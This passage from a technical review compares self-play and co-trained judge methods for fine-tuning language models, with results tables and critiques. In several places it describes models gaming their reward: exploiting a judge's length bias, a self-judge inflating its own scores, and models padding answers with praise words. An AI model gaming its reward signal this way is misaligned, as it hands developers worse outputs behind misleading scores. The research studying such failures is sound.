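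SPIN has no judge model, because an answer's source determines whether it wins. This rules out the usual form of judge exploitation, in which the Generator learns to write answers that get a better verdict. The drawback is that SPIN rewards resemblance to the reference answers even when that has little to do with quality. When asked how people commute in Southampton, the starting model gave precise percentages, while the reference answer began with a disclaimer about lacking current data. After one round of training, the model's answer began with a similar disclaimer. By the third round, its answer to a question about economic growth in Horsham began with the disclaimer and then quoted a forecast of 2.3% a year from a named report, although nothing in the training checks whether such figures are correct.

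### When the two answers become alike

As the model improves, it matches or beats the reference answer on more prompts. Wang, Chen and colleagues (2025) argue in *SPACE* that this makes SPIN unstable. In the extreme case where h and s are the same text, m is zero and the loss is 0.69 whatever the model's weights are, so training on that pair doesn't change the model.

Their remedy is to score the two answers separately. Write r for ln(p/q), the change in an answer's log-probability since the last round. With one generated answer for each human one, the loss becomes

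loss = −ln σ(r(h)) − ln σ(−r(s))

The first term falls only if the human answer becomes more likely, and the second only if the generated one becomes less likely. If the two are identical, the terms pull in opposite directions and the loss is lowest at r = 0, so the model stays where it is. The researchers compared the two methods on Mistral-7B, averaging ten benchmarks:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 | Round 5 |
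|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPIN | 48.42 | 48.51 | 47.82 | 49.33 | 48.61 | 48.57 |
| SPACE | 48.42 | 50.18 | 51.48 | 51.83 | 52.03 | 52.43 |

The improvement is clear, but identical answers are a weak explanation for it. A pair of identical answers has no gradient under SPIN, so it does no harm. The loss also does not become flat when the model matches the data, because two draws from the same distribution are usually different texts. Chen and colleagues' argument still supports leaving the model unchanged in that case.

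The paper's likelihood measurements are more convincing. During SPIN training, the margin between human and generated answers grew as intended, but only because the likelihood of the human answers fell more slowly than that of the generated ones. SPIN's loss allows this, as DPO's does. Under SPACE, the human answers became more likely.

Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) describe a related problem in *Your Self-Play Algorithm is Secretly an Adversarial Imitator*. When the model's answer is as good as the reference or better, the label is ambiguous or wrong, and the model may overfit to it. With only a few answers per prompt, the model can lower the loss by memorising which answers came from the reference data and which from the model. In their SPIN run, the size of the gradient started near 10,000 and soon fell to about 0.0001, as one would expect if the model had learned to separate nearly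 all the pairs and had little left to learn from them.

*Team-Based Self-Play With Dual Adaptive Weighting for Fine-Tuning LLMs* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tries a different remedy, pitting the model against a team of up to three past checkpoints and adjusting how much each one counts. In a test of a 1.5-billion-parameter model on grade-school mathematics, SPIN's score fell by 0.61 points in the third iteration, to 53.75, while the team-based method's rose by 1.37, to 56.56. Without the team, the method also lost 0.62 points. Old rejected answers also helped in *Temporal Self-Rewarding Language Models*, so two quite different training loops seem to benefit from an opponent that doesn't improve as fast as the model.

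### Preferences that go in circles

SPIN needs a reference answer for every prompt. SPPO, the method in *Self-Play Preference Optimization for Language Model Alignment* (2024), needs only the prompts, because a separate preference model compares the answers. Wu, Sun and colleagues also designed it to handle preferences that form a cycle.

Such cycles can arise even if every individual is consistent. Suppose three equally large groups of people rank three explanations of inflation, A, B and C:

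| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | A | B | C |
| Group 2 | B | C | A |
| Group 3 | C | A | B |

Suppose two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer B to C, and two thirds prefer C to A. In a Bradley-Terry model, A beats B with probability 2/3 only if its score is higher by ln 2, or about 0.69, and B must lead C by the same amount. A then leads C by 1.39, so the model predicts that A beats C 80% of the time, but A actually wins only 33% of the time. The best fit gives all three the same score, which predicts a 50% win rate for every pair and so captures none of the preferences.

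In SPPO, two models compete for the Judge's preference, and their chances of winning always add up to 1, which makes this a constant-sum game. The aim is the Nash equilibrium, here an even mixture of the three explanations. To approach it, the model plays against itself and shifts towards the answers that do well:

new p(y) is proportional to q(y) × exp(η × w(y))

Here q is the current model's probability for an answer y, w(y) is the chance that y beats an answer drawn from the current model, and η is the step size. If the current model gives A 60% of the time and B and C 20% each, then A wins 50% of its comparisons, B 43% and C 57%. If η is 1, the new probabilities are 59.9% for A, 18.7% for B and 21.4% for C.

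As C becomes more common, A starts to lose and B starts to win, so the model keeps changing. Wu and colleagues prove that the average of all the models converges to the equilibrium, but their theorem doesn't cover the last model, which is the one developers would use. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2025) explain in *Magnetic Preference Optimization* that the latest model in such a process tends to circle the equilibrium. They add a pull towards a reference model, which they periodically reset, and prove that the last model then converges too.

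The theorem and the experiments also use different step sizes. The proof requires a small η that shrinks as the number of rounds grows, while Wu and colleagues set η to 1,000. An exact update of that size would put almost all the probability on C after one round, and the model would then switch from one explanation to another without ever mixing them. As with SPIN, real training stops well before an exact update.

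### What SPPO does in practice

The Judge in the experiments was PairRM, a model with only 0.4 billion parameters that others had trained on human preferences. It stayed frozen throughout. In each of three rounds, the Generator wrote five answers to each of about 20,000 prompts and PairRM compared them with one another. Wu and colleagues kept the answers with the highest and lowest scores and fitted the change in each one's log-probability to its estimated win rate:

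loss = [ln(p(y)/q(y)) − η × (w(y) − ½)]²

Like SPACE, SPPO sets a separate target for each answer, so the margin between two answers can't grow while both become less likely. An answer that wins half its comparisons should stay as likely as before, one that wins more than half should become more likely, and one that wins less than half should become less likely.

Wu and colleagues ran DPO and a related method, IPO, with the same Judge and the same prompts. IPO pushes the margin towards a fixed value. All three began from Mistral-7B-Instruct:

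| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (AlpacaEval 2.0), SPPO | 17.11% | 24.79% | 26.89% | 28.53% |
| The same, DPO | 17.11% | 23.81% | 24.23% | 22.30% |
| The same, IPO | 17.11% | 23.78% | 21.08% | 20.06% |
| Average answer length, SPPO | 1,676 | 1,855 | 2,019 | 2,163 |
| The same, DPO | 1,676 | 1,723 | 2,028 | 2,189 |
| The same, IPO | 1,676 | 1,693 | 2,660 | 2,760 |
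| Average of six benchmarks, SPPO | 65.74 | 66.67 | 66.75 | 66.40 |
| The same, DPO | 65.74 | 65.62 | 65.38 | 64.52 |

On a stronger starting model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, SPPO raised the length-controlled win rate from 22.92% to 38.77%, and the benchmark average rose in every round.

The IPO run is a clear case of a Generator exploiting its Judge. PairRM preferred the final IPO model's answers to the final SPPO model's 55% of the time, but the IPO model's length-adjusted GPT-4 ratings were far lower. Wu and colleagues attribute this to PairRM's bias towards long answers. Both Generators were trained against the same frozen Judge for the same number of rounds, so the choice of loss can affect how far a Generator exploits a weakness. The SPPO model's answers also became 29% longer, so its loss didn't remove the incentive to write longer answers.

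SPPO's ability to handle circular preferences probably doesn't explain why it won. Wu and colleagues had PairRM compare eleven models with one another, including every round of all three methods. The results contain no cycle, so a single ranking predicts the winner of every pairing. Preferences on individual prompts may still have been circular and averaged out, but there is no evidence in the experiment that they mattered. The loss and its separate targets are a more likely explanation.

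### Imitation and its ceiling

Li, Zhang and colleagues argue that SPIN and SPPO are both forms of adversarial imitation learning, a method from robotics. In this method, one model learns a score that separates an expert's behaviour from the learner's, and the learner then changes its behaviour to raise its score. When no score can separate the two, the learner has copied the expert.

SPIN fits this description, with the reference answers as the expert and λ × ln(p/q) as the score. The paper shows that, for λ of at least 1, each ideal round multiplies the KL divergence from the data to the model by at most 1 − 1/λ. Ordinary supervised training minimises the same divergence, so in theory both methods arrive at the same model. Any advantage SPIN has must come from how it reaches that model, for example by making better use of a small dataset.

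Li, Zhang and colleagues tested this family of methods on 50,000 UltraChat examples. They included a new method of their own, SPIF, which fits ln(p/q) to a fixed positive target for reference answers and a fixed negative one for the model's own. Averaging their four main benchmarks after three rounds gives:

| | Start | Supervised training | SPIN | SPACE | SPIF |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 63.2 | 64.9 | 64.8 | 65.7 | 66.7 |
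| Mistral-7B | 63.2 | 64.3 | 64.5 | 64.8 | 65.5 |
| Qwen3-14B | 72.9 | 73.3 | 73.4 | 73.6 | 74.0 |

SPIN was steady here, but on average it did no better than supervised training. It did score higher in grade-school mathematics, by 0.6 points on Qwen3-4B and 2.2 on Mistral-7B. The two methods with separate targets did better on all three models.

If these methods work by imitation, what they imitate limits how much a model can improve. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that a fixed set of human answers limits SPIN, and Li, Zhang and colleagues conclude that no method in this family can improve a model indefinitely. They also ran SPIF for six rounds, and its average score levelled off after the third. This is consistent with such a limit, although training can stall for other reasons.

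A SPIN model that matched its data perfectly would have the same average quality, mistakes and variety as the data. In theory, SPIN shouldn't cause mode collapse, because it aims to match a whole distribution rather than find a single best answer. The published results are mostly accuracy scores and win rates, which don't measure whether outputs stay varied in practice.

Large gains on a benchmark also do not mean that a model has passed the ceiling. SPIN's biggest improvement was in mathematics, from 26.76% to 38.97%. But plain Mistral-7B, from which SPIN's starting model was built, scored 37.68% on the same benchmark when Wang, Chen and colleagues tested it. The test setups may differ slightly, but SPIN seems mostly to have restored an ability that supervised training had suppressed.

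SPPO is limited by its Judge rather than by a set of reference answers, because its update imitates the Judge's preferences, as Li, Zhang and colleagues show. Recognising a good answer is often easier than writing one, and PairRM improved Generators about twenty times its size. A model trained this way could in principle write better answers than any its Judge was trained on, as long as the Judge still ranks them correctly. Once the Judge no longer does, further training only teaches the model the Judge's mistakes, as happened with IPO and long answers. The limit is fixed only because the Judge is, and a Judge that learned during training could raise it.

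## Training the judge along with the generator

A frozen Judge gives the Generator a fixed target, and *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) cites this stability as the benefit of not updating a reward model during training. But a fixed Judge can become less useful as the Generator trains, either because the Generator learns to exploit its blind spots or because every answer gets the top score. Zong, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Co-Evolution in Agentic Systems*, compare this to the Red Queen effect in biology, where a species must keep evolving because its competitors do. They argue that lasting progress requires both sides to adapt.

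Co-training updates the generator and the Judge during the same run, so the Judge needs its own training data. The source of that data matters at least as much as whether the Judge is trained, because if the data comes from the Judge's own judgments, a high score late in training may no longer mean what it meant at the start.

### A model that judges its own judgments

Yuan and colleagues' self-rewarding loop trains only on answers, so any improvement in judging is a side effect. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* (2024) also trains the judge, without adding human data to the loop. One model writes answers, grades them and then, as the "meta-judge", compares its own grades.

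They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct and first trained it on Yuan and colleagues' grading examples. In each of four rounds, the model wrote seven answers to each of 5,000 prompts and graded every answer 11 times, each time with a short justification and a score out of 5. The average score decided which answers formed preference pairs. The pairs of judgments took more work:

1. For each prompt, the researchers chose the answer whose 11 scores varied most, because the Judge was least certain about it.
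2. The model read two judgments of that answer alongside the grading rubric and decided which was more accurate. It did this for every pair of judgments in both orders, which makes up to 110 comparisons per prompt.
3. The researchers weighted the wins to offset any preference for one position. If judgments shown first won 70% of the time, a win from first place counted 0.3 and a win from second place 0.7.
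4. A Bradley-Terry model converted the wins into a score for each judgment.
5. The highest- and lowest-scoring judgments became a preference pair, unless the winner was too long.

DPO trained the model on both kinds of pairs in the first two rounds, and only on answer pairs in the last two. The researchers compared this with plain self-rewarding, and in both runs they took steps to keep answers from growing longer. "Start" is the model after training on the grading examples:

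| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Length-controlled win rate (AlpacaEval 2.0), meta-rewarding | 25.47% | 27.85% | 32.66% | 35.45% | 39.44% |
| The same, self-rewarding | 25.47% | 26.93% | 30.38% | 34.87% | 35.49% |
| Harder prompts (Arena-Hard), meta-rewarding | 24.2% | 25.1% | 27.4% | 27.6% | 29.1% |
| The same, self-rewarding | 24.2% | 23.2% | 26.3% | 28.2% | 27.3% |
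| Agreement with human rankings, meta-rewarding | 63.20% | 57.73% | 66.64% | 63.35% | 62.96% |
| The same, self-rewarding | 63.20% | 63.04% | 64.14% | 60.23% | 61.48% |

Meta-rewarding led by 4 points on AlpacaEval. It also scored slightly above SPPO, which reached 38.77% starting from the same Llama model and using an outside judge. On Arena-Hard, meta-rewarding led by only 1.8 points, and each score there has a margin of error of about 2 points.

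The evidence that the Judge improved is weaker. Its agreement with people peaked in round 2 and ended slightly below where it started. On 170 pairs of answers that GPT-4 had ranked, the final Judge agreed with GPT-4 57.4% of the time, compared with 53.0% for the self-rewarding Judge, a difference of about eight pairs. When each Judge instead picked its own best and worst answers for GPT-4 to compare, the two agreed with GPT-4 about equally often (64.5% and 64.4%). Most of the lead on AlpacaEval appeared in round 4, two rounds after the last training on judgments. Meta-rewarding produced a better Generator, but it's not clear that a better Judge was the reason.

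### How the Judge became generous

The meta-judge developed strong biases within two rounds. It chose the judgment with the higher score 63% of the time in the first round and 98% in the second. It also began to favor whichever judgment came first. When two judgments gave the same score, it chose the first one 48% of the time in the first round and 88% in the second.

A feedback loop probably caused the bias towards high scores. Judgments that gave higher scores initially won somewhat more often, so DPO trained the model to score higher, and the same weights then served as the meta-judge. The Judge's average score rose from 4.1 to more than 4.7 out of 5. It could still rank some answers because it gave scores such as 4.75 and 4.9, although its instructions specified whole numbers.

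The researchers acknowledge that the bias towards high scores made the judge less able to distinguish between responses, and that position bias hindered further improvement in the third round. They corrected for two known biases, position and length, one at a time. But nothing in the loop established the correct score, so the model could satisfy the meta-judge by raising all the scores.

### Learning from an answer key

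*RL Tango* (2025) prevents this kind of drift by training the Judge against known answers to mathematics problems. The Generator starts from Qwen2.5-Math-7B and the Judge from Qwen2.5-7B, so the Judge is initially worse at mathematics than the model it judges.

With an answer key, one might wonder why a Judge is necessary. The key shows only whether the final answer is right, while the Judge also marks each step of the solution. If a solution has K steps, each one earns 1/K when the Judge approves it and −1/K when it doesn't, so adding steps doesn't in itself raise the reward. The Generator's advantage combines the two sources:

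advantage = (1 − α) × advantage from the answer key + α × advantage from the Judge's marks

With GRPO, α starts at 0.1 and decays towards 0.001. The Judge therefore has most of its influence early in training, and exploiting it later adds little to the Generator's reward.

The Judge earns 1 point when its overall verdict matches the answer key and up to 0.8 for following the required format. Nobody labels the individual steps. The researchers expected the Judge to get better at checking steps because this would help it reach the right overall verdict, and it appears to have done so. On ProcessBench, a set of mathematics solutions with annotated errors, the trained Judge scored 43.9, compared with 32.6 for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a model of the same size and family that was only prompted for a critique.

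The Generator also improved. After 200 steps, it averaged 46.1% on five mathematics benchmarks, compared with 37.0% for GRPO with the answer key alone. Its average on four benchmarks outside mathematics rose from 57.6% to 61.1%. The paper highlights a doubling of accuracy on the AIME 2025 competition, but that exam has 30 problems, and the model went from solving three to six. The rise from 74.6% to 81.4% on 500 easier problems is better evidence.

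*RL Tango* also reports that the Generator matched ordinary GRPO's 200-step performance in 60 steps. That count leaves out the Judge's training, which had 40 warm-up steps and then one step for every three of the Generator's. Including these brings the total to 120 steps.

Even with the answer key, the Judge collapsed. Most of the Generator's solutions were wrong early in training, so the Judge quickly learned to earn a high reward by rejecting everything. The fix was to weight each example by one over the square root of the number of examples of its kind, correct or wrong. If 90% of solutions are wrong, each correct one then counts three times as much as each wrong one, which reduces the ratio of total weight between wrong and correct solutions from 9 to 1 to 3 to 1.

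To test whether both models needed to learn, the researchers used a simpler task, joining the last letters of a list of words. When they froze the Judge, the Generator made no progress for 20 steps and ended up performing worse than a Generator trained without a Judge. When they froze the Generator, the Judge soon stopped improving, presumably because the Generator produced no new kinds of solutions.

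### Learning from the majority

An answer key is often unavailable. Pan, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *CoVerRL*, replace it with the most common answer among many attempts, and use the Judge to catch cases where the majority is wrong. A single model plays both roles:

1. The model attempts each problem 32 times, and the most common answer becomes the provisional label.
2. The model then judges up to eight of the solutions that reached this answer. If it approves half or fewer, the problem is dropped from that round.
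3. For the Judge's own training, the correct verdict on the majority answer is "correct", and on the least common answer it is "incorrect". Each kind supplies the same number of examples.
4. Whenever the Judge rejects a solution, the model tries to correct it six times.
5. GRPO updates the model on all three tasks: solving, judging and correcting.

Pan and colleagues trained three models on mathematics problems and averaged their accuracy on three mathematics benchmarks and one of graduate-level science:

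| | Majority vote alone | CoVerRL, first attempt | CoVerRL, after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 33.1% | 36.9% | 38.7% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 30.0% | 33.2% | 35.3% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.1% | 43.8% | 45.8% |

The paper's headline gains of 4.7 to 5.9 points are for when the model can check its answer and try again. On the first attempt, the gains are 2.7 to 3.8 points.

On Qwen3-1.7B, the share of correct labels rose from 75% to 88% during training, but stayed near 70% with majority voting alone. The Judge caught about 22% of the wrong answers at first and nearly half by the end, while rejecting about 5% of the right ones. If 70% of majority answers were correct, a Judge that caught half the wrong ones and rejected 5% of the right ones would leave a set that is 82% correct. Reaching 88% would therefore also require better majority answers, which fits the claim that the two roles helped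 each other.

But the Judge still accepted half of the wrong answers, and it was then trained to treat accepting them as correct. The method works only because the most common answer is right more often than the least common one. If the model has a widespread misconception, the vote and the Judge may both be wrong in the same way.

CoVerRL's Judge also needed protection against collapse. When Pan and colleagues combined majority voting with an earlier method that didn't balance the two kinds of examples, the Judge came to reject nearly everything, and final accuracy fell from about 45% to almost zero. They attribute this to the Judge overfitting to signs of error, because correct solutions resemble one another while wrong ones vary. The unbalanced version also used PPO instead of GRPO, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of balancing. When they turned off the model's extended reasoning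 in another run, its verdicts shrank within 100 steps to phrases like "The answer is correct", and accuracy was lower.

The researchers also removed parts of the method one at a time. Averaging their four benchmarks for the first attempt on Qwen3-1.7B gives:

| | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Full method | 36.9% |
| No filtering of labels by the Judge | 34.6% |
| No training of the Judge | 33.4% |
| Majority vote alone | 33.1% |

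Without its own training, the Judge contributed almost nothing. But the model kept 1.5 points of its 3.8-point gain even when the Judge no longer filtered the labels. Training a model to judge and correct may therefore improve its answers directly when the roles share weights, whether or not the verdicts improve the training data. This makes it harder to attribute a method's gains to a more accurate Judge.

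### Using checkable tasks to train a general Judge

Majority voting needs answers that can match exactly, so it doesn't work for essays. In training Kimi K2 (2025), Moonshot instead had the model judge its own responses to open-ended requests. Moonshot's announcement gives research reports as an example of work without a verifiable reward.

Before reinforcement learning, Moonshot trained K2 to judge with a mixture of public and in-house preference data. During reinforcement learning, K2 compared its answers in pairs against several sets of written criteria. Some described the assistant's general values, some aimed to prevent reward hacking, and others were instructions that human annotators had written for particular contexts. K2 also worked on tasks with checkable results, such as mathematics and programming. Moonshot kept updating the judge with the results of K2's current answers to these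 tasks, so that an outside signal could correct its judgments.

This relies on judging skill carrying over from checkable tasks to open-ended ones. CoVerRL offers a limited test, because its models trained only on mathematics but also judged answers to science questions. Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy in judging these answers rose from 35.7% to 58.4%, while Llama's fell slightly, from 56.9% to 55.2%. Even the better result is weak evidence about judging essays, since the science questions also had definite answers. K2's strong performance is inconclusive too, because its developers changed many other things at the same time.

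### Keeping the Judge frozen

The frozen Judges in the *RL Tango* and *CoVerRL* experiments were untrained models that were bad at judging, which may be why they seemed much worse than Judges that learn. A fairer test would train the Judge first and then freeze it.

*SCOPE* shows that even an untrained Judge can work if it has better information than the model it grades. A proposer reads a Wikipedia article and writes a task from it. The frozen Judge also reads the article and writes specific grading criteria. The solver sees only the task and has to search for the information. The Judge can then check whether an answer contains a particular date or name, which is much easier than deciding whether the answer is good in general.

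On eight open-ended benchmarks, three rounds raised the average score from 24.4 to 34.8 for Qwen2.5-7B, from 37.7 to 43.1 for Qwen3-8B and from 30.7 to 38.5 for OLMo-3-7B. Training with the same Judge on about 9,000 curated prompts gave the three models similar scores of 33.4, 41.5 and 39.0. In a longer run, Qwen3-8B was still improving in the sixth round, reaching 44.8, but the gain per round had fallen from 2.0 points to 0.4. Continued improvement over several rounds therefore does not prove that a Judge has to learn.

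The researchers also varied the size of the Judge for one round of training. Models from 4 to 32 billion parameters were about equally good at applying the criteria, and the final scores differed by only 0.7 points. When a 4-billion-parameter model wrote the criteria, the average score was 2.8 points lower than with the usual 8-billion-parameter model, because the smaller model often left out facts from the article and wrote criteria that almost any relevant answer would meet. A 32-billion-parameter model raised the average by only 0.5 points. At this scale, the quality of the criteria limited the Judge more than its ability to grade.

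*Reward Engine* (2026) tests the reward for tool-using AI agents on counterexamples before use and repairs the weaknesses it finds. It accepts a repair only after rechecking the cases collected so far, then freezes the reward while it is in use. This gives the Generator a stable target without assuming that the first version of the Judge was good enough.

### Answers that keep getting longer

A Judge's preference for long answers persists whether the Judge is trained or frozen. *Meta-Rewarding Language Models* counters this by choosing the shortest of the high-scoring answers as the preferred one and the longest of the low-scoring answers as the rejected one. A setting ρ (rho) determines how close two scores must be to count as equally good. If the scores for a prompt run from 3 to 5 and ρ is 0.4, the preferred answer is the shortest one scoring at least 4.2, and the rejected answer is the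 longest one scoring 3.8 or less.

The researchers tried several settings in the last round of plain self-rewarding:

| ρ | Win rate | Length-controlled win rate | Average length (characters) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (scores only) | 36.11% | 34.68% | 2,063 |
| 0.1 | 35.37% | 35.49% | 2,005 |
| 0.3 | 31.95% | 35.83% | 1,806 |

Shorter answers lowered the ordinary win rate but slightly raised the length-controlled win rate. The setting with the highest length-controlled win rate had the lowest ordinary one. Simply excluding pairs whose preferred answer exceeded 2,500 characters gave a length-controlled win rate of only 32.90%.

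The meta-rewarded model needed stronger length control. The researchers used ρ = 0 in the first round, when they also excluded very long preferred answers, then 0.32 for two rounds and 0.4 in the last. With ρ at 0 in the last round, its answers would have averaged 2,212 characters instead of 2,003. The meta-judge also preferred long judgments, so the researchers excluded pairs in which the winning judgment was too long. Using Starling-RM-34B, a much larger reward model, as an outside Judge didn't solve the problem either. The length-controlled win rate after one round was 24.63%, instead of 27.85% with the model's own Judge, and the researchers suspect that Starling-RM-34B also favoured length.

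*SCOPE* multiplies the Judge's score by a penalty instead. Answers of up to 1,024 tokens keep their full score. Beyond that, the multiplier falls smoothly to about half at 1,536 tokens and 5% at 2,048. When the researchers removed the penalty from the Qwen3-8B run, the model did about as well as before for two rounds. In the third, its average fell to 32.8, below the 37.7 it had before training. It had learned to shorten its private reasoning to make room for longer visible answers, and training eventually broke down.

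Moonshot set a token limit for each type of task in K2's training and penalised answers that exceeded it. All these remedies count characters or tokens, and the model can lower the count only by writing less. The count is a simple outside signal, but it works only because developers already know about the bias toward long answers. A preference for confident language or elaborate formatting would be harder to measure.

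### How fast the Judge should learn

If both roles learn, developers must also choose how often to update each. *RL Tango* updates the Judge once for every three Generator updates, but the researchers chose this ratio because the Generator learned more slowly, not to prevent drift. *A Tiny, Exact Lab for Judge-Policy Self-Play* (Sarr, 2026) studies the effect of update speed directly, using a toy simulation published on a personal website. The simulation involves no language, but it allows exact measurements that would be impossible with a real model.

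The Generator in the simulation is a small neural network that writes sequences of four symbols from an alphabet of eight, so there are only 4,096 possible outputs. Each has a fixed true quality that the Judge, another small network, can't see. The Judge begins with a partly accurate ranking and then learns from the Generator's outputs. Because there are so few sequences, Sarr could calculate the Generator's average quality exactly, as well as the correlation between the Judge's ranking of all the sequences and the true one:

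| | True quality | Judge's correlation with the truth |
|---|---|---|
| Judge updated after every Generator update | 1.594 | 0.449 |
| Frozen Judge | 1.610 | 0.718 |
| Judge updated once per 10 Generator updates | 1.912 | 0.674 |
| The same, plus correction on a few true labels | 1.977 | 0.715 |
| Average of several Judges | 1.747 | 0.480 |
| Judge periodically reset | 1.770 | 0.718 |
| Judge continually corrected with true quality | 2.214 | 0.993 |

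When both networks updated at the same rate, true quality rose in the first iteration and then hardly changed. By the third iteration, the Generator produced nearly the same sequence every time. The Judge's scores kept rising, so anyone watching only those scores would have thought training was going well. Mode collapse and judge drift reinforced each other because the Judge was learning from a narrower and narrower set of outputs.

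Updating the Judge a tenth as often preserved variety for longer and led to better outputs. Part of the improvement may be due to chance, because one of the five baseline runs ended much worse than the others and lowered the baseline's average. Averaging several Judges raised quality to 1.747, which Sarr attributes to avoiding such bad runs rather than reaching a higher peak. Slower updates gained about twice as much over the baseline, so perhaps half their benefit also comes from avoiding bad runs. Sarr also tried updating the Judge every 2, 5 and 10 steps and reported only the best result.

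The frozen Judge ranked sequences more accurately overall than the slowly updated one but produced a worse Generator. This may be because the correlation covers all 4,096 sequences, while the Generator soon produces only a few of them. A Judge can rank most sequences correctly and still be wrong about the best ones, and occasional updates may help it rank the sequences the Generator writes.

Correcting the Judge with the true quality worked best by a wide margin. Sarr treats this as an upper bound, since developers who knew the true quality of every output wouldn't need a Judge. Mathematics with an answer key comes close to that situation, which may explain why *RL Tango* can update its Judge so often. The simulation suggests updating the Judge slowly in open-ended tasks without such corrections, but it doesn't show how slowly for a language model.

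## Two models that swap roles during training

A model that spends a whole training run in one role may become useless outside it. *Stronger-MAS* (2025) describes an extreme example, in which two copies of Qwen3-1.7B trained together on a path-planning task, one as the planner and the other as the tool user. The pair reached 96% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 6% when the researchers swapped the two models after training.

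In role rotation, two models swap roles during training, so each has to learn both. Direct comparisons between rotating and fixed roles exist for two methods, CORY and Agon. In both methods, the two models are Generators. One answers first, and the other reads the first one's work before answering. An answer key, program tests or a separate classifier provides the scores, so neither model acts as the Judge.

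### A pioneer and an observer

Ma, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Coevolving with the Other You*, introduced CORY as an add-on to ordinary reinforcement learning. It starts with two copies of the same language model, which they call the pioneer and the observer:

1. The pioneer reads the prompt and writes an answer.
2. The observer reads the prompt and the pioneer's answer, then writes its own.
3. A reward function scores both answers. Each model receives the sum of the two scores, minus a KL penalty for its own drift from the starting model.
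4. PPO updates each model separately.
5. After every five iterations, the models swap roles.

The summed reward rewards the pioneer for writing answers that help the observer. It has much less effect on the observer, because the pioneer's score is fixed before the observer writes. Adding that score changes the reward of every answer the observer could give by the same amount.

Ma and colleagues also tried multiplying the partner's score by weights from −5 to 5. Negative weights reward a model when its partner fails, and models trained with them did much worse at the task. One likely reason is that a pioneer can then get a higher reward by misleading the observer than by answering well.

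### Two reasons to swap

The observer always has the other model's answer in its prompt and may come to depend on it, which Ma and colleagues call prompt bias. This matters because users send only a question, and a model that has learned to improve existing answers may be poor at writing one from scratch. Swapping roles makes the observer answer from the question alone for a while. Both models then train on both kinds of prompt, and developers can keep either one. *Heterogeneous Agent Collaborative Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also describes CORY's role exchange as a means of making each model usable on its own.

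The second reason, Ma and colleagues argue, is that the observer faces less conflict between earning reward and staying close to the starting model. The observer can build on the answer the pioneer has already found, so it can put more of its learning into staying close to the starting model. After a swap, the observer becomes the pioneer and brings this skill to the harder role.

### Film reviews and school mathematics

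The first experiment used GPT-2 Large (774 million parameters). The model received the first two to eight tokens of a film review and had to continue it in a positive tone, and a small sentiment classifier scored the result. The pioneer's prompt contained only those opening tokens, while the observer's also included the pioneer's sentence and a statement that the sentence could be made more positive.

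After 100 iterations, CORY and ordinary PPO earned similar rewards, but the PPO model's KL divergence was more than twice as high. Both CORY models ended at about the same level, so either can be used afterwards. Because CORY trains twice as many parameters as PPO on a single model, Ma and colleagues also ran PPO on GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. Its KL divergence kept rising too, so model size is an unlikely explanation. The amount of data could still explain the difference, because CORY generates two answers per prompt and Ma and colleagues did not run PPO with twice the data.

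The second experiment used a compressed version of Llama-2-7b-chat on grade-school mathematics. A correct final number earned 1 point and anything else earned 0. PPO's reward peaked after about 50 iterations and then declined, while CORY's was steadier and higher, with a much lower KL. The CORY model solved 18% of the test problems on the first attempt. Ma and colleagues repeated the comparison with four strengths of the KL penalty, from 0.00001 to 0.01, and CORY achieved a better combination of reward and KL at every strength.

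In the main mathematics runs, CORY's learning rate was ten times PPO's. Ma and colleagues had searched for the settings that made PPO most stable and then adjusted the rate for CORY. They also tested both methods at both rates. At the higher rate, PPO broke down and CORY didn't, which supports their claim that CORY is less sensitive to its settings. At the lower rate, on a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, PPO's reward rose steadily while its KL divergence from the starting model grew faster and faster, and CORY's reward did not improve. Ma and colleagues count CORY's stable KL in that run as avoiding collapse, but KL also stays low when a model learns nothing.

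### CORY without the swap

To test the effect of swapping, Ma and colleagues repeated the film-review experiment with fixed roles. Both models still earned good rewards, but their KL divergence was much higher than in the full method. The observer drifted considerably less than the pioneer.

Another run kept the swaps but hid the pioneer's answer from the observer. Rewards became unstable, and KL was again higher than in the full method. Neither model could influence the other's score, so summing their rewards only added noise. In this experiment, swapping roles helped keep KL low only when the observer could see the pioneer's answer.

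These results fit the idea that swapping roles passes on what the observer learns, but they provide little evidence about prompt bias. A biased observer should do badly when the pioneer's answer is missing, but Ma and colleagues do not report that test. Prompt bias also can't explain why the fixed pioneer drifted so far, because that model always answered from the opening words alone.

The observer's low KL may be partly due to how the penalty is computed. During training, the penalty compares the observer with the original GPT-2 given the same prompt. That prompt already contains the pioneer's increasingly positive sentence, so the original model probably continues it positively too. The observer can then earn a high reward without moving far from the original model. It's unclear whether this also lowers the KL in the published curves, because the paper defines KL with the full prompt when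 it describes training but with only the opening words when it describes the curves.

The ablation is also narrow, covering one task and one small, old model with three random seeds. Ma and colleagues swapped the roles every five iterations in both experiments and did not report trying other intervals.

### What a low KL leaves open

Ma and colleagues conclude that CORY resists "distribution collapse", meaning that a model over-optimises and becomes highly biased. Their evidence is the KL curves and a few sample outputs. The samples do show that PPO went wrong. The PPO model continued one film review with twelve words of praise in a row, four of them "marvelous". In mathematics, the PPO model answered a question, then invented another and kept going until it hit the token limit.

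CORY's samples are better but still not good. One review reads "I find it hard to believe that we've all had wonderful amazing", which suggests that this model had also learned to raise its classifier score with words of praise. In one of the two examples meant to contrast CORY with a broken PPO model, CORY answers a question about nuts and dried fruit by discussing notebooks, though this may be a misprint.

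None of this measures whether a model gives varied answers to the same prompt. As the cat name example showed, KL doesn't measure this either, and even two models with the same KL can differ greatly in variety. If a model always writes one review that originally had a probability of 1%, its KL is −ln 0.01, or 4.6. The KL is also 4.6 if the model chooses among a thousand reviews whose original probabilities added up to 1%, and keeps their original proportions.

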